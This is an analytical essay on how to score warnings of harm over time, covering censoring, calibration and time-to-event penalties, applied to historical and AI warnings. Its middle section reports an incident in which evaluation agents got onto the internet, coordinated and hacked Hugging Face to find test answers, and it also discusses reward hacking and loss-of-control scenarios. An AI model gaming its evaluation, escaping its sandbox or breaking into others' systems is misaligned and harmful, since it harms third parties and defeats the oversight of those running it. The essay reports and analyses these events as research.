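A list that starts with warnings rather than proven harms avoids most of this trouble. The European Medicines Agency publishes the suspected side effects that its safety committee discusses, including those that lead to no action. *Characteristics of drugs safety signals that predict safety related product information update* used the cases from September 2012 to May 2016 but left out those still under assessment. That was sensible for comparing signals that led to a change with those that did not, but anyone estimating lags from the same records should include the unfinished cases and treat them as censored.

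### Why the famous cases were slow

Famous histories distort S(t) in the opposite direction. The main warnings about asbestos, cigarettes, leaded petrol and CFCs had lags of 32, 18, 48 and 14 years, a median of 25. People remember these cases partly because they took so long. During a long lag, more people are exposed, companies accumulate more documents that lawyers can find, and the delay itself becomes newsworthy. Harms that doctors notice and regulators remove within a year give people much less to write about.

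Aminorex, a slimming drug, went on sale in 1962. Doctors reported damage to the heart and lungs in 1967, and the drug left the market that year. A related drug, cloforex, was launched in 1965 and had both its first report of harm and its first withdrawal in 1967. In *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2015) looked at medicines withdrawn because of deaths. Of the 81 launched after 1950, 31 left the market within a year of the first reported death, while 38 took more than two years. The longest wait on their full list was 56 years, for the sedative phenobarbital, which Sweden withdrew in 1985.

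Suppose that official bodies prove 80 of 100 true warnings after five years and the other 20 after forty. The average lag is 12 years. If historians write up one in twenty of the fast cases and half of the slow ones, their books will contain four fast cases and ten slow ones. Slow cases will then make up more than two-thirds of the warnings in the books, compared with a fifth of all true warnings, and the average lag in the books will be 30 years.

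The history of asbestos shows the same bias. Most accounts begin with Deane's warning and focus on the long wait that followed, but the later warnings about lung cancer and mesothelioma had lags of five and four years, respectively. Adding these two warnings to the four main cases lowers the median lag from 25 years to 16.

Drug withdrawals are also an unrepresentative standard, because a doctor knows which patients took a drug and when, and a regulator can remove one product without rebuilding an industry. By contrast, nobody had a list of the people who breathed exhaust from leaded petrol. The lag for a typical warning about technology probably lies between those in the two sets of cases, but neither set shows where.

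The two distortions sometimes cancel out, but not reliably. *BETS* (2020) found two errors of this kind in early estimates of the time from infection to symptoms in COVID-19. Right truncation made the time look too short, and ignoring the growth of the epidemic made it look too long. In some studies the errors almost balanced, but the estimates were still unreliable for the slowest cases.

The choice of list greatly affects the result. Suppose a warning has been open for ten years, with p at 40 per cent, exponential lags and no refutations. The chance that it is true is 34 per cent using the four famous cases (median lag 25 years), 17 per cent using the full list of withdrawn medicines (six years) and 6 per cent using the medicines launched after 1960 (three years).

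S(t) should therefore come from harms that resemble the one in the warning, especially in how long they take to appear and how closely people watch for them. Asbestos is a fair comparison for a new dust that might scar the lungs, but a bad one for a chemical suspected of causing seizures within hours. The scorer should also choose the comparison in advance, because otherwise defenders of a failed warning can look for a slower precedent and critics for a faster one.

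## Scoring warnings that give a date or a probability before the deadline

If a warning says how likely the harm is and by when, the scorer doesn't have to look for comparable cases, and the warning can't stay open forever. But scoring it before the deadline introduces a new distortion, because the warning can come true as soon as the harm occurs but can't fail until the deadline passes.

### True early, false only at the deadline

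Suppose 100 people each warn of a different harm and correctly put its chance at 30 per cent within 30 years. If the risk is the same every year, it is about 1.2 per cent a year.

| Years since the warnings | Harm has happened | Deadline passed without it | Open | Base rate, open dropped | Base rate, open called false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 0 | 89 | 100% | 11% |
| 20 | 21 | 0 | 79 | 100% | 21% |
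| 29 | 29 | 0 | 71 | 100% | 29% |
| 30 | 30 | 70 | 0 | 30% | 30% |

Suppose 100 warnings each give a 30 per cent chance of harm within 30 years, and 30 of them come true, 11 by year 10. A scorer who leaves out the open warnings will find that 100 per cent came true through year 29, then only 30 per cent once the other 70 expire at the deadline. A scorer who counts open warnings as false will find that 11 per cent came true at year 10, and may conclude that the warners exaggerated the risk almost threefold, even though their probabilities were accurate.

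Reassurances have the opposite problem. If a sceptic says that no serious accident will happen before 2050, we have to wait until 2050 to know that she was right, but an accident could prove her wrong sooner. Before the deadline, the only such claims that can be scored are the ones that have failed.

### Perfect forecasts that look too low

A single outcome cannot refute a forecast of 30 per cent, so the usual test is calibration, which means checking whether events given a 30 per cent chance happen about 30 per cent of the time. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, showed that even a perfect forecaster fails this test if the scorer checks too soon.

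One simulation included 100,000 events, each with its own deadline, and a forecaster who knew the exact chance that each would happen in time. It compared the forecasts with the outcomes known at each of ten successive dates. Among the outcomes known at the first nine dates, events had happened more often than the forecaster predicted, so the forecasts looked too low. The forecasts matched the outcomes only at the tenth date, when every deadline had passed.

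Lehmann found the same bias in real forecasts from Metaculus, a forecasting website. In August 2024 he collected 435,259 forecasts by 12,795 people on 2,018 events with known outcomes. For 35 of the events, the deadline had not yet passed. One question asked whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by 11 September 2026, which they did in August 2021. Including these 35 events raised the measured share of events that happened, for a given forecast, by 1.47 percentage points.

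These 35 events were only 1.7 per cent of the total, but they caused a large shift because they all had the same outcome. If 30 per cent of the other 1,983 events happened, adding 35 that all happened would raise the overall share by about 1.2 percentage points. The bias was no larger because most Metaculus questions run for months. For warnings about harms decades away, nearly all the early verdicts would come from events like these.

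### Waiting for the deadline

Lehmann's remedy is to score only forecasts whose deadline has passed, which means discarding some known outcomes. Suppose that, alongside the 100 warnings with 30-year deadlines, another 100 people each put the chance of a harm within ten years at 30 per cent, and that this probability is also correct. After ten years, 30 of the short-deadline harms have happened and 70 have not, while 11 of the long-deadline harms have happened. Counting every known outcome gives 41 out of 111, or 37 per cent. Leaving out the 11 long-deadline harms gives the correct 30 per cent.

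The rule must depend on the deadline and not on whether the outcome is known. Researchers who test the forecasting skill of AI language models have made the mistake of choosing questions because the answers are known. They often use questions about the recent past so that they can mark the answers immediately. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) compare this to a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. If the traveller already knows the answer, it must be yes, because a no could not be confirmed until 2040. One published test used only questions settled by January 2024, and one of them was whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8 per cent of the questions in that test, and at least 10 per cent in another, gave away their answers in this way.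 They recommend keeping a question only if the tester could have confirmed the answer by now, whatever it turned out to be.

The rule excludes many warnings about slow harms. A scorer in 2026 could use a warning from 2000 with a deadline of 2020 but not one with a deadline of 2050. The warnings that qualify will mostly be about harms that people expected soon, and their accuracy may be a poor guide to that of the rest.

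### A probability for each year

In 2008 the US Geological Survey published the chances of large earthquakes in different parts of California over the next 30 years. In 2019 earthquakes of up to magnitude 7.1 struck near Ridgecrest, in an area where the survey had given a less than 10 per cent chance of an earthquake above magnitude 6.7. Lehmann points out that the survey's forecasts look too low when judged by the earthquakes so far, but that they can't be fully tested until 2038.

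A scorer who can't wait for the deadline could assume the risk is the same every year. A 10 per cent chance over 30 years then becomes just under 4 per cent over the first 11, and the scorer can compare figures like this with what has happened across all the areas. In the example of the 100 warnings, the same assumption predicts 11 harms by year 10, which matches the actual number.

Constant risk is a bad assumption for slow diseases, though it may be reasonable for earthquakes. If the 100 warnings were about illnesses with a latency of at least 20 years, a scorer who assumed constant risk would expect 11 to have come true by year 10, find that none had, and wrongly conclude that the warners had greatly exaggerated.

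Lehmann prefers to ask forecasters for a probability for each year. A forecaster could then say the chance is zero for 20 years and rises to 30 per cent over the following ten. Scorers could check the forecast at any date without guessing what she meant.

### Scoring the forecast up to today

Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, explain how to score such a forecast when the event may not have happened yet. All three work at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, which forecasts when rivers will flood. The method compares the forecast with the outcome at every moment up to a cut-off and ignores everything later:

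penalty = ∫₀ᵀ [P(s) − H(s)]² ds.

Here P(s) is the chance the forecaster gave that the event would happen by time s. H(s) is 0 until the event happens and 1 from then on, and T is the time from the forecast to the cut-off. A lower penalty is better.

Suppose Anna and Ben warn of the same harm. Anna's probability that it will have happened rises evenly from zero to 60 per cent by year 10, and Ben's rises evenly from zero to 20 per cent. At year 5, Anna's probability is 30 per cent and Ben's is 10 per cent. The score uses the squared gap between each probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the harm has happened and 0 if it has not. If the harm has not happened by year 5, the squared gaps are 0.09 for Anna and 0.01 for Ben. If it has just happened, they are 0.49 and 0.81. Each person's penalty is the sum of their squared gaps over the ten years.

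| What happens | Anna's penalty | Ben's penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No harm by year 10 | 1.20 | 0.13 |
| Harm after 5 years | 1.70 | 3.63 |
| Harm after 9 years | 1.06 | 0.75 |

Ben scores better in the last row even though the harm happened, because it had not yet happened in nine of the ten years, and his lower figures were closer to the truth in those years. Anna scores better only if the harm happens within about eight and a half years.

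One case is weak evidence of who is the better forecaster. Even if Anna's probabilities are exactly right, there will be no harm by year 10 in four cases out of ten, and Ben will score better in all of them. Over many cases, the person with the right probabilities gets the lower average penalty. If Anna is right, the averages are 1.80 for her and 2.33 for Ben. If Ben is right, they are 0.87 for him and 1.40 for Anna. If Anna is right, her expected lead would exceed the usual margin for chance after about 35 independent warnings like this one.

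Scoring only the events that have already happened gives misleading results. Taggart and colleagues simulated 10,000 products that fail after varying numbers of months, and several forecasters who predicted when each would fail. One forecaster made the best possible use of good information. Another had the same information but systematically predicted failure too soon. After four months, about 21 per cent of the products had failed. On those products alone, the pessimistic forecaster had the lower average penalty, 0.237 against 0.315. When the researchers scored every product up to a cut-off of six months, the accurate forecaster had the lower penalty, 0.232 against 0.275. A scorer who looks only at harms that have already happened will similarly favour the most pessimistic warners.

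The Bureau has used the method to compare two flood-forecasting systems. In more than 81 per cent of cases, the river did not reach even the minor flood level within the seven-day forecast period, but the comparison still showed that one system was more accurate.

The cut-off can change the ranking of imperfect forecasters. In the simulation, one well-informed forecaster predicted failure too late, while another knew less but used what he knew correctly. The well-informed forecaster scored better at six months but worse at twelve. An early score measures only how good the forecast has been so far. Scorers should therefore fix the cut-off before they see the results. They should also compare only people who forecast the same harm over the same years, since penalties grow with time.

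### Why median dates can be scored and average dates cannot

Many people would rather name a date than list yearly probabilities. A scorer can use the date if it is the forecaster's median, the point by which she thinks the harm is as likely as not to have happened. The scorer treats any date after the cut-off as the cut-off date, then sets a penalty proportional to the gap between the forecast and the outcome.

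Suppose that in 2000 one warner gives a median date of 2020 for a harm and another gives 2050, and that the harm has not happened by 2026. The first warner's gap is six years, and the second's is zero because neither her date nor the harm has arrived. If the harm had happened in 2010, their gaps in 2026 would have been 10 and 16 years.

The method also works for other points in the forecast, such as the date by which the warner sees a 10 per cent chance of harm. Each year that this date is too late must then count nine times as much as each year that it is too early.

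An average date can't be scored fairly before the outcome is known, because it depends on what the forecaster expects after the cut-off. Suppose two warners agree that the chance of harm rises evenly to 60 per cent by year 10. If the harm hasn't come by then, one expects it in year 12 and the other in year 100. Both have a median of about 8.3 years, but their average dates are 7.8 years and 43 years. Since they agree completely about the first ten years, nothing that happens in that time can favour one over the other.

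The problem remains even if averages that fall after the cut-off are set aside. Taggart and colleagues proved this by constructing two forecasts that are identical up to the cut-off but have different averages, both before it. With a cut-off of ten years, for example, the averages could be 8 years and about 7.6 years. No scoring rule that uses only the first ten years can make each average the best answer for the person who believes it.

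A warner who thinks the harm will probably never happen has no median date for it. She can still give a probability that it will have happened by each year, levelling off at, say, 20 per cent, and a scorer can check the probabilities for years up to any cut-off date.

### Rewards for predicting early harm

Scoring can also affect what people forecast. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, studied forecasters who are rewarded as soon as an event happens and who value early rewards more than late ones. Suppose an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening early and a 10 per cent chance of happening late, so its true probability is 30 per cent. A forecaster who values early rewards twice as much as late ones, and whose reward depends on the squared error, does best by reporting 42 per cent.

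They looked for this in the records of 202 active Metaculus forecasters, using only events whose outcome was certain to be known by August 2024. For events that happened 30 per cent of the time, the average forecast was about 33 per cent if the date was fixed, as with an election, and about 36 per cent if the event could happen early. The difference remained after they compared predictions made by the same forecaster and adjusted for topic. They accept that a mental bias specific to unscheduled events could have the same effect. But in a small set of questions that asked whether something would not happen, forecasts were too low, which fits the reward explanation better.

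Impatience leads warners to make forecasts that are too high. Scoring those forecasts too soon makes them look too low, so the two errors can offset each other, and a group of warners who exaggerated might look well calibrated in an early tally.

Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a related way to cheat, using the question of whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030. The site averages each forecaster's score over the time a question is open. If the averaging stopped when someone landed, a forecaster could gain by starting near 100 per cent and lowering the figure later, because the question can be settled early only by a yes. On the site's scale, a 50 per cent forecast scores zero, and a 90 per cent forecast scores +85 if right and −232 if wrong. Suppose a forecaster gives 90 per cent in the first year of a ten-year question and 10 per cent after that. She would average +85 if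 the landing came at the end of the first year and +53 if it never came, and would lose points only if it came later. Metaculus prevents this by always averaging over the full ten years and counting zero for the time after a landing, which reduces her +85 to about +8.5.

Hoga and Lehmann think the best general way to deal with forecasters' impatience for rewards is to ask about fixed dates and give the reward only on those dates, even if the event happens sooner. If forecasters gave a probability for each year, they could receive smaller rewards at the end of each year, whether or not the harm had occurred. An impatient forecaster would then have no reason to favour either outcome. This would not help with public warnings, because a warner whose prediction comes true early gains a reputation immediately, whatever the scoring rule.

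### What a warner would have to provide

To be scored before the deadline, a warning needs a start date, either a yearly probability or a median date, and an event that people can recognise when it happens. For slow harms, the recognisable event is the hardest of these to provide. The penalty formula treats an event that nobody has seen as one that has not happened. Lead from exhaust was harming children long before 1973, but a scorer in 1950 would have recorded no harm and penalised anyone who had forecast it. A warner can avoid this by forecasting when an official body will accept proof of harm, or when a measurement such as average blood lead will pass a stated level.

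A warner should also state what she assumes people will do, as the US National Academy of Sciences did in its ozone forecasts. If she leaves this out and governments act on her warning, she will lose points because the harm she helped to prevent did not occur.

Few historical warnings meet these requirements. Lucy Deane gave no date by which others would accept the injury she described, and Yandell Henderson did not say how fast lead poisoning would build up. The 1976 swine flu warning is an exception because it named the following winter. A scorer could supply dates and probabilities for the others, but would already know the outcome. Scoring undated warnings therefore still depends on the counting rules and on estimates of cumulative incidence.

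## Which AI warnings have come due, and when their clocks started

Few warnings about AI give a date or a probability, and many were about systems that did not yet exist. A scorer who counts the years since such a warning will include years when the harm was impossible.

### Years that should not count

In a 1951 talk, the British mathematician Alan Turing said that once machines could think, we should at some stage "have to expect the machines to take control". They have not done so in the 75 years since, but that is hardly evidence against him, because for most of that time no computer could hold a sensible conversation.

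Turing's claim is a conditional warning, because it applies only once certain systems exist. Its follow-up time is 75 years, but its time at risk, the part of follow-up during which the harm could have occurred and been noticed, begins only when somebody is using such systems. The systems don't have to be on sale, since a model that a company runs only in its own laboratory can still do harm.

Suppose ten people in 2006 each warn of a different harm from a kind of machine that comes into use in 2024, and two of the harms occur in 2026. Following ten warnings for 20 years gives 200 years of follow-up, or one harm per 100 years. But the harms were possible only in the last two years, so each warning was at risk for two years and the ten together for 20, which makes one harm per ten years. A scorer who used the first rate to judge the remaining warnings would underestimate the danger tenfold.

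### Can a warner postpone the deadline for ever?

A sceptic can object that this rule lets people who issue warnings escape judgement. Whenever a new model does no great harm, they can reply that it was not capable enough. If "capable enough" just means able to cause the disaster, only the disaster itself could show that the clock had started, so the warning could never be scored as wrong.

The objection is right about warnings of that kind. To avoid it, a warner has to name the condition in advance and say how other people will recognise it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) came close. It warned of accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour by badly designed AI systems. It said accidents would become a bigger problem as developers made more use of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, as systems and their surroundings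 became more complex, and as people let systems act with less supervision. It also said that an agent, a system that acts by itself, might need to be "quite sophisticated" to game its rewards dangerously. The paper gave no figures or dates, but anyone could check later whether the trends had continued.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, is much more specific. It has AI taking over AI research and becoming far more capable than people during 2027. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) lists the signs the group is tracking. In the scenario, AI makes research on AI software 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, and the leading company reaches yearly revenue of $55 billion and a value of $2.5 trillion. If such signs fail to appear, readers will know that the condition is further off than *AI 2027* predicted.

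Scorers can close most of the remaining loophole by treating a warning as new when the warner changes its condition, and judging the old one on its original terms. A warner can still choose a condition so remote that nobody alive will see it met. That protects her from refutation, but it also means she can't cite present-day events as support.

### Systems that game their objectives

Amodei and colleagues illustrated their warning with an imaginary cleaning robot. If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, it might switch off its vision. This is reward hacking, which means earning the reward in a way that defeats its purpose. If they reward it only for moving a box, it might knock over a vase in its path, because nothing in its objective protects the vase.

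Reward hacking was already happening in 2016. In one well-known case, an agent playing a boat-racing game kept collecting the same targets and never finished the race. Researchers predicted that such problems would become more important as systems became more capable and took on bigger roles. This prediction was hard to test until agents could work for long periods on real computers, which became common only around 2025.

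In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could find security flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that were supposed to work separately and offline got onto the internet and began leaving messages for one another. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test.

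OpenAI names reward hacking as a main cause. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Most agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating, but they continued the attack because they believed that the marking also checked how they had found it. It did not, so continuing did not improve their scores.

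Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet, but the managers who dealt with a related breakdown in early July did not know how serious this was. Anyone scoring the 2016 warning in June would therefore have found no public sign that it was coming true.

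The basic facts are in little doubt. OpenAI had good reason to play them down, and Hugging Face published its own account. The independent research groups METR and Redwood Research also investigated, although Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The warning is best scored as vindicated, after ten years of follow-up but only a year or two at risk. A strict scorer could leave it open because no official body has yet ruled on the matter.

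OpenAI had set the agents hacking tasks and reduced their safeguards, so the incident doesn't show how often such incidents happen in ordinary use. But Hugging Face had no part in the test, and one agent noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized".

The incident is weaker evidence for the claim that AI systems will try to escape human control. OpenAI had said that the models were acting only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem", and a Hugging Face employee who studied the attack gave a similar account, according to an earlier report in Fortune (2026). Some agents did drift from their own tasks and start collecting passwords and access for the group, which is closer to the loss of control that people fear. But OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July, the day a security alert exposed the activity. Amodei and colleagues had made a more modest claim, which did come true.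 They had deliberately kept it separate from scenarios about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, because they thought such discussions could become needlessly speculative.

### The decision to hold back GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could write coherent paragraphs, but withheld the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) suggested that people might use it to produce fake news, impersonate others online, or automate abuse, spam and phishing. The AI developer François Chollet was among those who called the decision fear-mongering and a publicity stunt, according to VentureBeat.

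OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full one in November. By then, researchers working with OpenAI had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, but the company had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". In a survey, people gave the full model's writing a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version already public.

The delay in releasing GPT-2 probably did not prevent the harm. Several researchers reproduced the model in whole or in part during 2019, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and other developers had released larger models before November. Nine months is a short follow-up, and OpenAI admitted that it could not know of every threat. But spam and fake news cause damage quickly, so nine months of follow-up is stronger evidence here than Emery Hayhurst's 27 months were for leaded petrol.

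OpenAI's warning looks wrong about GPT-2 itself. The company had partly hedged by calling its decision to withhold the full model an experiment and saying it was not sure the decision was right. It also warned about large models more broadly. In August 2019 it wrote that their problems would "grow, rather than diminish, over time", and in November it said misuse was more likely if their writing became more reliable. The critics were right about GPT-2, but its harmlessness is little evidence that the much better programs released to the public from late 2022 are harmless too.

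### Disinformation in the 2024 elections

Those programs faced an early test in 2024, when many countries held elections. In *These are the 3 biggest emerging risks the world is facing* (2024), the World Economic Forum called false information the most severe short-term risk facing the world and said AI was amplifying it. Tech Policy Press recalled that Věra Jourová, a European commissioner, had compared AI deepfakes of politicians (realistic fake images, video or sound) to "an atomic bomb" that could change how people vote.

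In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University reviewed every case in a database kept by the magazine *Wired*. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. One candidate who had lost his voice, for instance, openly used a copy of it to speak to voters. For each of the other 39, they estimated that somebody could have made similar material without AI for a few hundred dollars at most.

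The best-known case was a recorded phone message that imitated President Biden's voice and urged people in New Hampshire not to vote. It reached up to 20,000 voters, but a human impersonator could have recorded it just as easily. One monitoring group found that fakes made without AI were seven times as common in the American election as those made with AI. Tech Policy Press also reported that the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, had found no significant evidence that AI altered results.

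Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted that AI would make little difference, so they were in effect assessing their own forecast. Their database also can't include fakes that nobody detected, and the number of fakes doesn't show how many people saw or believed them. A small effect could have gone unnoticed, but one large enough to justify Jourová's comparison probably would have been noticed. By Hansen and Tickner's threshold of 67 per cent confidence, the warning that AI would swing the 2024 elections is refuted. The weaker warning that people would use AI to try to deceive voters came true.

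Whether later elections are safe depends on why the fakes had so little effect. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that lies were already easy to produce, and the hard part is reaching people willing to believe them. If so, more realistic fakes will not change much. But their argument applies less well to chatbots that discuss politics with voters one at a time, so the broader warning about AI and elections remains unresolved.

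### How *AI 2027* has fared so far

Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, also overestimated AI propaganda in his 2021 forecast of the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises the forecast as almost entirely right but lists a rise in AI propaganda among its misses. The blog's author helped write *AI 2027*, so he is not a neutral judge.

*AI 2027* made predictions for 2025 that its authors graded early in 2026. They put progress on the measurable predictions at about 65 per cent of the forecast pace and judged that most of the others were on schedule.

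| Prediction | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue by the end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The software score had started at 72 per cent, so it rose by 2.5 points instead of the forecast 13.

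The overall figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. The authors averaged within categories first, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. Averaging the predictions individually gives 75 per cent. One of their graphs also contained a mistake. The length of coding task that AI could complete grew at 1.04 times the pace their model implied, but only 0.66 times the pace in the graph they originally shared. A strict scorer should use the graph, since that was the forecast readers saw.

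At 65 per cent of the forecast pace, the rapid advance that the scenario places in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The authors also expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moves the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. *AI 2027* therefore overestimated the pace of progress in 2025, but the disaster it warns of is not yet due. Slower progress delays the start of the period of risk, but is little evidence of what will happen after that.

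One of the scenario's predictions, that training agents to write code would also make them good hackers, looks more accurate now than when it was graded. The authors wrote early in 2026 that it was unclear how well AI could hack without human help, and the attack on Hugging Face has since shown that it can do so.

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, defended its level of detail in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026). He said that vague claims are more likely to be true, but specific ones are useful even when any particular one is unlikely. Specific claims are also much easier to score. However, a LessWrong commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can score the claim that a model shares its makers' aims until something goes badly wrong.

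### Slow harms from everyday use

ChatGPT, which brought this kind of AI to the general public, appeared at the end of November 2022. Some of the harms that people expect from its everyday use, including loss of skills, emotional dependence and fewer jobs for beginners, would build up slowly. These resemble the harms of asbestos and tobacco more than other predicted AI harms do, because they could affect many people a little at a time and each has other possible causes. As of October 2026, the public has been exposed to this kind of AI for just under four years. Officials had already decided that leaded petrol was safe enough by the time it had been on sale that long.

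Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gave an early warning about emotional dependence on machines. In the 1960s he wrote a simple program that imitated a therapist, and in a 1976 book he described his alarm at how quickly people became emotionally involved with it. Fifty years have passed since the book, but for most of that time few people had access to a program that conversed well enough to be worth confiding in.

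In March 2025 researchers at MIT and OpenAI published a trial of 981 people who used ChatGPT every day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two kinds of voice, and to personal, impersonal or free conversation. People who used the chatbot more were lonelier, spent less time with others and were more dependent on it. But the researchers did not assign how much people used it, so loneliness may have led people to talk to the chatbot more. This objection is much more plausible than R. A. Fisher's similar one about smoking, since lonely people have an obvious reason to seek company. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, and four weeks is too short to reveal a dependence that takes years to develop, so the warning remains open.

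The warning about jobs has a deadline. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, first author of the 2016 paper on accidents and by then head of the AI company Anthropic, said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. That August, three Stanford economists, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, published the best-known evidence on the question. They used monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to compare jobs in which AI could do much of the work with jobs in which it could not. Since late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to the others. There was no such fall among older workers in the same jobs.

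The economists compared workers within the same firm, so firm-wide job cuts would not explain the result. Critics pointed instead to the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 and to over-hiring by technology companies during the pandemic. If firms responded to these pressures by hiring fewer beginners, particularly in software, the result would look much the same. A Danish study of 25,000 workers in exposed occupations found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours, and ruled out average effects larger than 1 per cent. Researchers at Yale and the Brookings Institution found that the mix of American occupations was not changing much faster than it had after the arrival of personal computers or the internet.

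These findings are compatible, because young people in the most exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce and a fall in their hiring would barely change a national average. The Stanford study is reasonable evidence that their job prospects have worsened, but it does not establish how much of the fall is due to AI. The 13 per cent drop is also far from the half in Amodei's warning, which stays open until May 2030.

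Employment, unlike loneliness, has a long official record from before 2022, as ozone did at Halley Bay, so economists should be able to settle the question about jobs sooner. Psychologists will have more and more trouble finding people who don't use chatbots, which would leave them without an unexposed comparison group, as Robert Kehoe was when everyone's blood contained lead.

### Loss of control and extinction

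In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and company leaders signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement gave no date or condition, and like Turing's warning, it is still open. Its time at risk starts when there are systems that could defeat determined human efforts to control them. That time has barely begun, if at all, and experts do not agree on how to recognise such a system.

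An extinction warning can never be scored as vindicated, because nobody would be left to score it. A warning about a lasting loss of control could be vindicated if people survived, but the Hugging Face attack was not such a loss. During the attack, agents evaded controls and worked together for days without permission. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", but it does not prove the extinction warning right.

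Researchers can test some of the steps that might lead to a catastrophe. One fear is that AI will help people with no scientific training make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks like those involved in building a virus. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and AI models without safety filters, and the other 76 access to the internet alone.

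Four people with AI completed the three main tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). This null result is weak because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

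Other measures favoured AI slightly. Most people managed to grow cells, with success rates of 69 per cent in the AI group and 55 per cent in the other, a difference just within the range of chance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a very large effect, but it doesn't show whether AI gave a modest benefit or none.

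The result also applies only to the models of mid-2025. Participants got the two newest in August, the last one four days before the trial ended, and all the models are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do. The participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40 per cent of the AI group never gave it a picture to examine. The correct entry in a record of warnings is "no clear effect within eight weeks, with mid-2025 models".

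### Dates and time at risk

Time at risk ends in October 2026, or at the verdict if that came earlier. Where no consensus body has ruled, the last column gives the most reasonable reading of the evidence.

| Warning | Issued | Clock starts | Time at risk | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable agents will game their objectives and do harm | 2016 | about 2025 | 1 to 2 years | Vindicated |
| People will misuse GPT-2 on a large scale | 2019 | 2019 | about 7 years | Probably refuted |
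| AI fakes will swing the 2024 elections | by early 2024 | 2024 | 1 year | Refuted at 67 per cent confidence |
| AI will bring disaster soon after it automates its own research (*AI 2027*) | 2025 | mid-2028 to mid-2030, by the authors' revised estimate | none yet | Open |
| People will become emotionally dependent on chatbots | 1976 | late 2022 | almost 4 years | Open |
| AI will eliminate half of entry-level office jobs | 2025 | 2025 | over 1 year | Open until 2030 |
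| AI will help untrained people make dangerous viruses | by 2023 | about 2023 | about 3 years | Open |
| Machines will take control | 1951 | disputed | little or none | Open |

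## What historical lags imply for AI warnings that are still open

Five of the eight AI warnings scored above are still open. Sceptics often conclude that these warnings are wrong because people have warned about AI for years and nothing terrible has happened. Asbestos and leaded petrol show that this reasoning can fail, but not that it fails for AI.

### The sceptics' case

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for six months. No pause followed, and *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence* (daveshap, 2025) says "nothing bad happened either". This blunt argument is weak because the letter asked for caution and gave no date for a disaster.

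David Sacks, then the White House's special adviser for AI, criticized a more specific prediction. In an August 2025 post, he wrote that the "Doomer narratives" had predicted a rapid take-off, in which the leading model improves itself and leaves the others behind. Instead, he wrote, the leading models had similar test scores and kept overtaking one another, though he granted that this could change. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprints the post with an endorsement from the economist Tyler Cowen, and Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) concluded that the fear of one dominant model now looked far-fetched. Sacks's evidence counts against predictions of a runaway leader by mid-2025, but hardly at all against predictions of a later one, or of harm from several companies' systems at once.

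Regulators had used the amount of computation used to train a model as a rough sign of danger, with thresholds at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations. Krishnan points out in *The AI vibe shift* that developers have since passed both thresholds, and that anyone can download some of the resulting models. Chinese companies released several above the lower threshold, many with very little safety training by the American standards of 2023, and no wave of catastrophic hacking followed.

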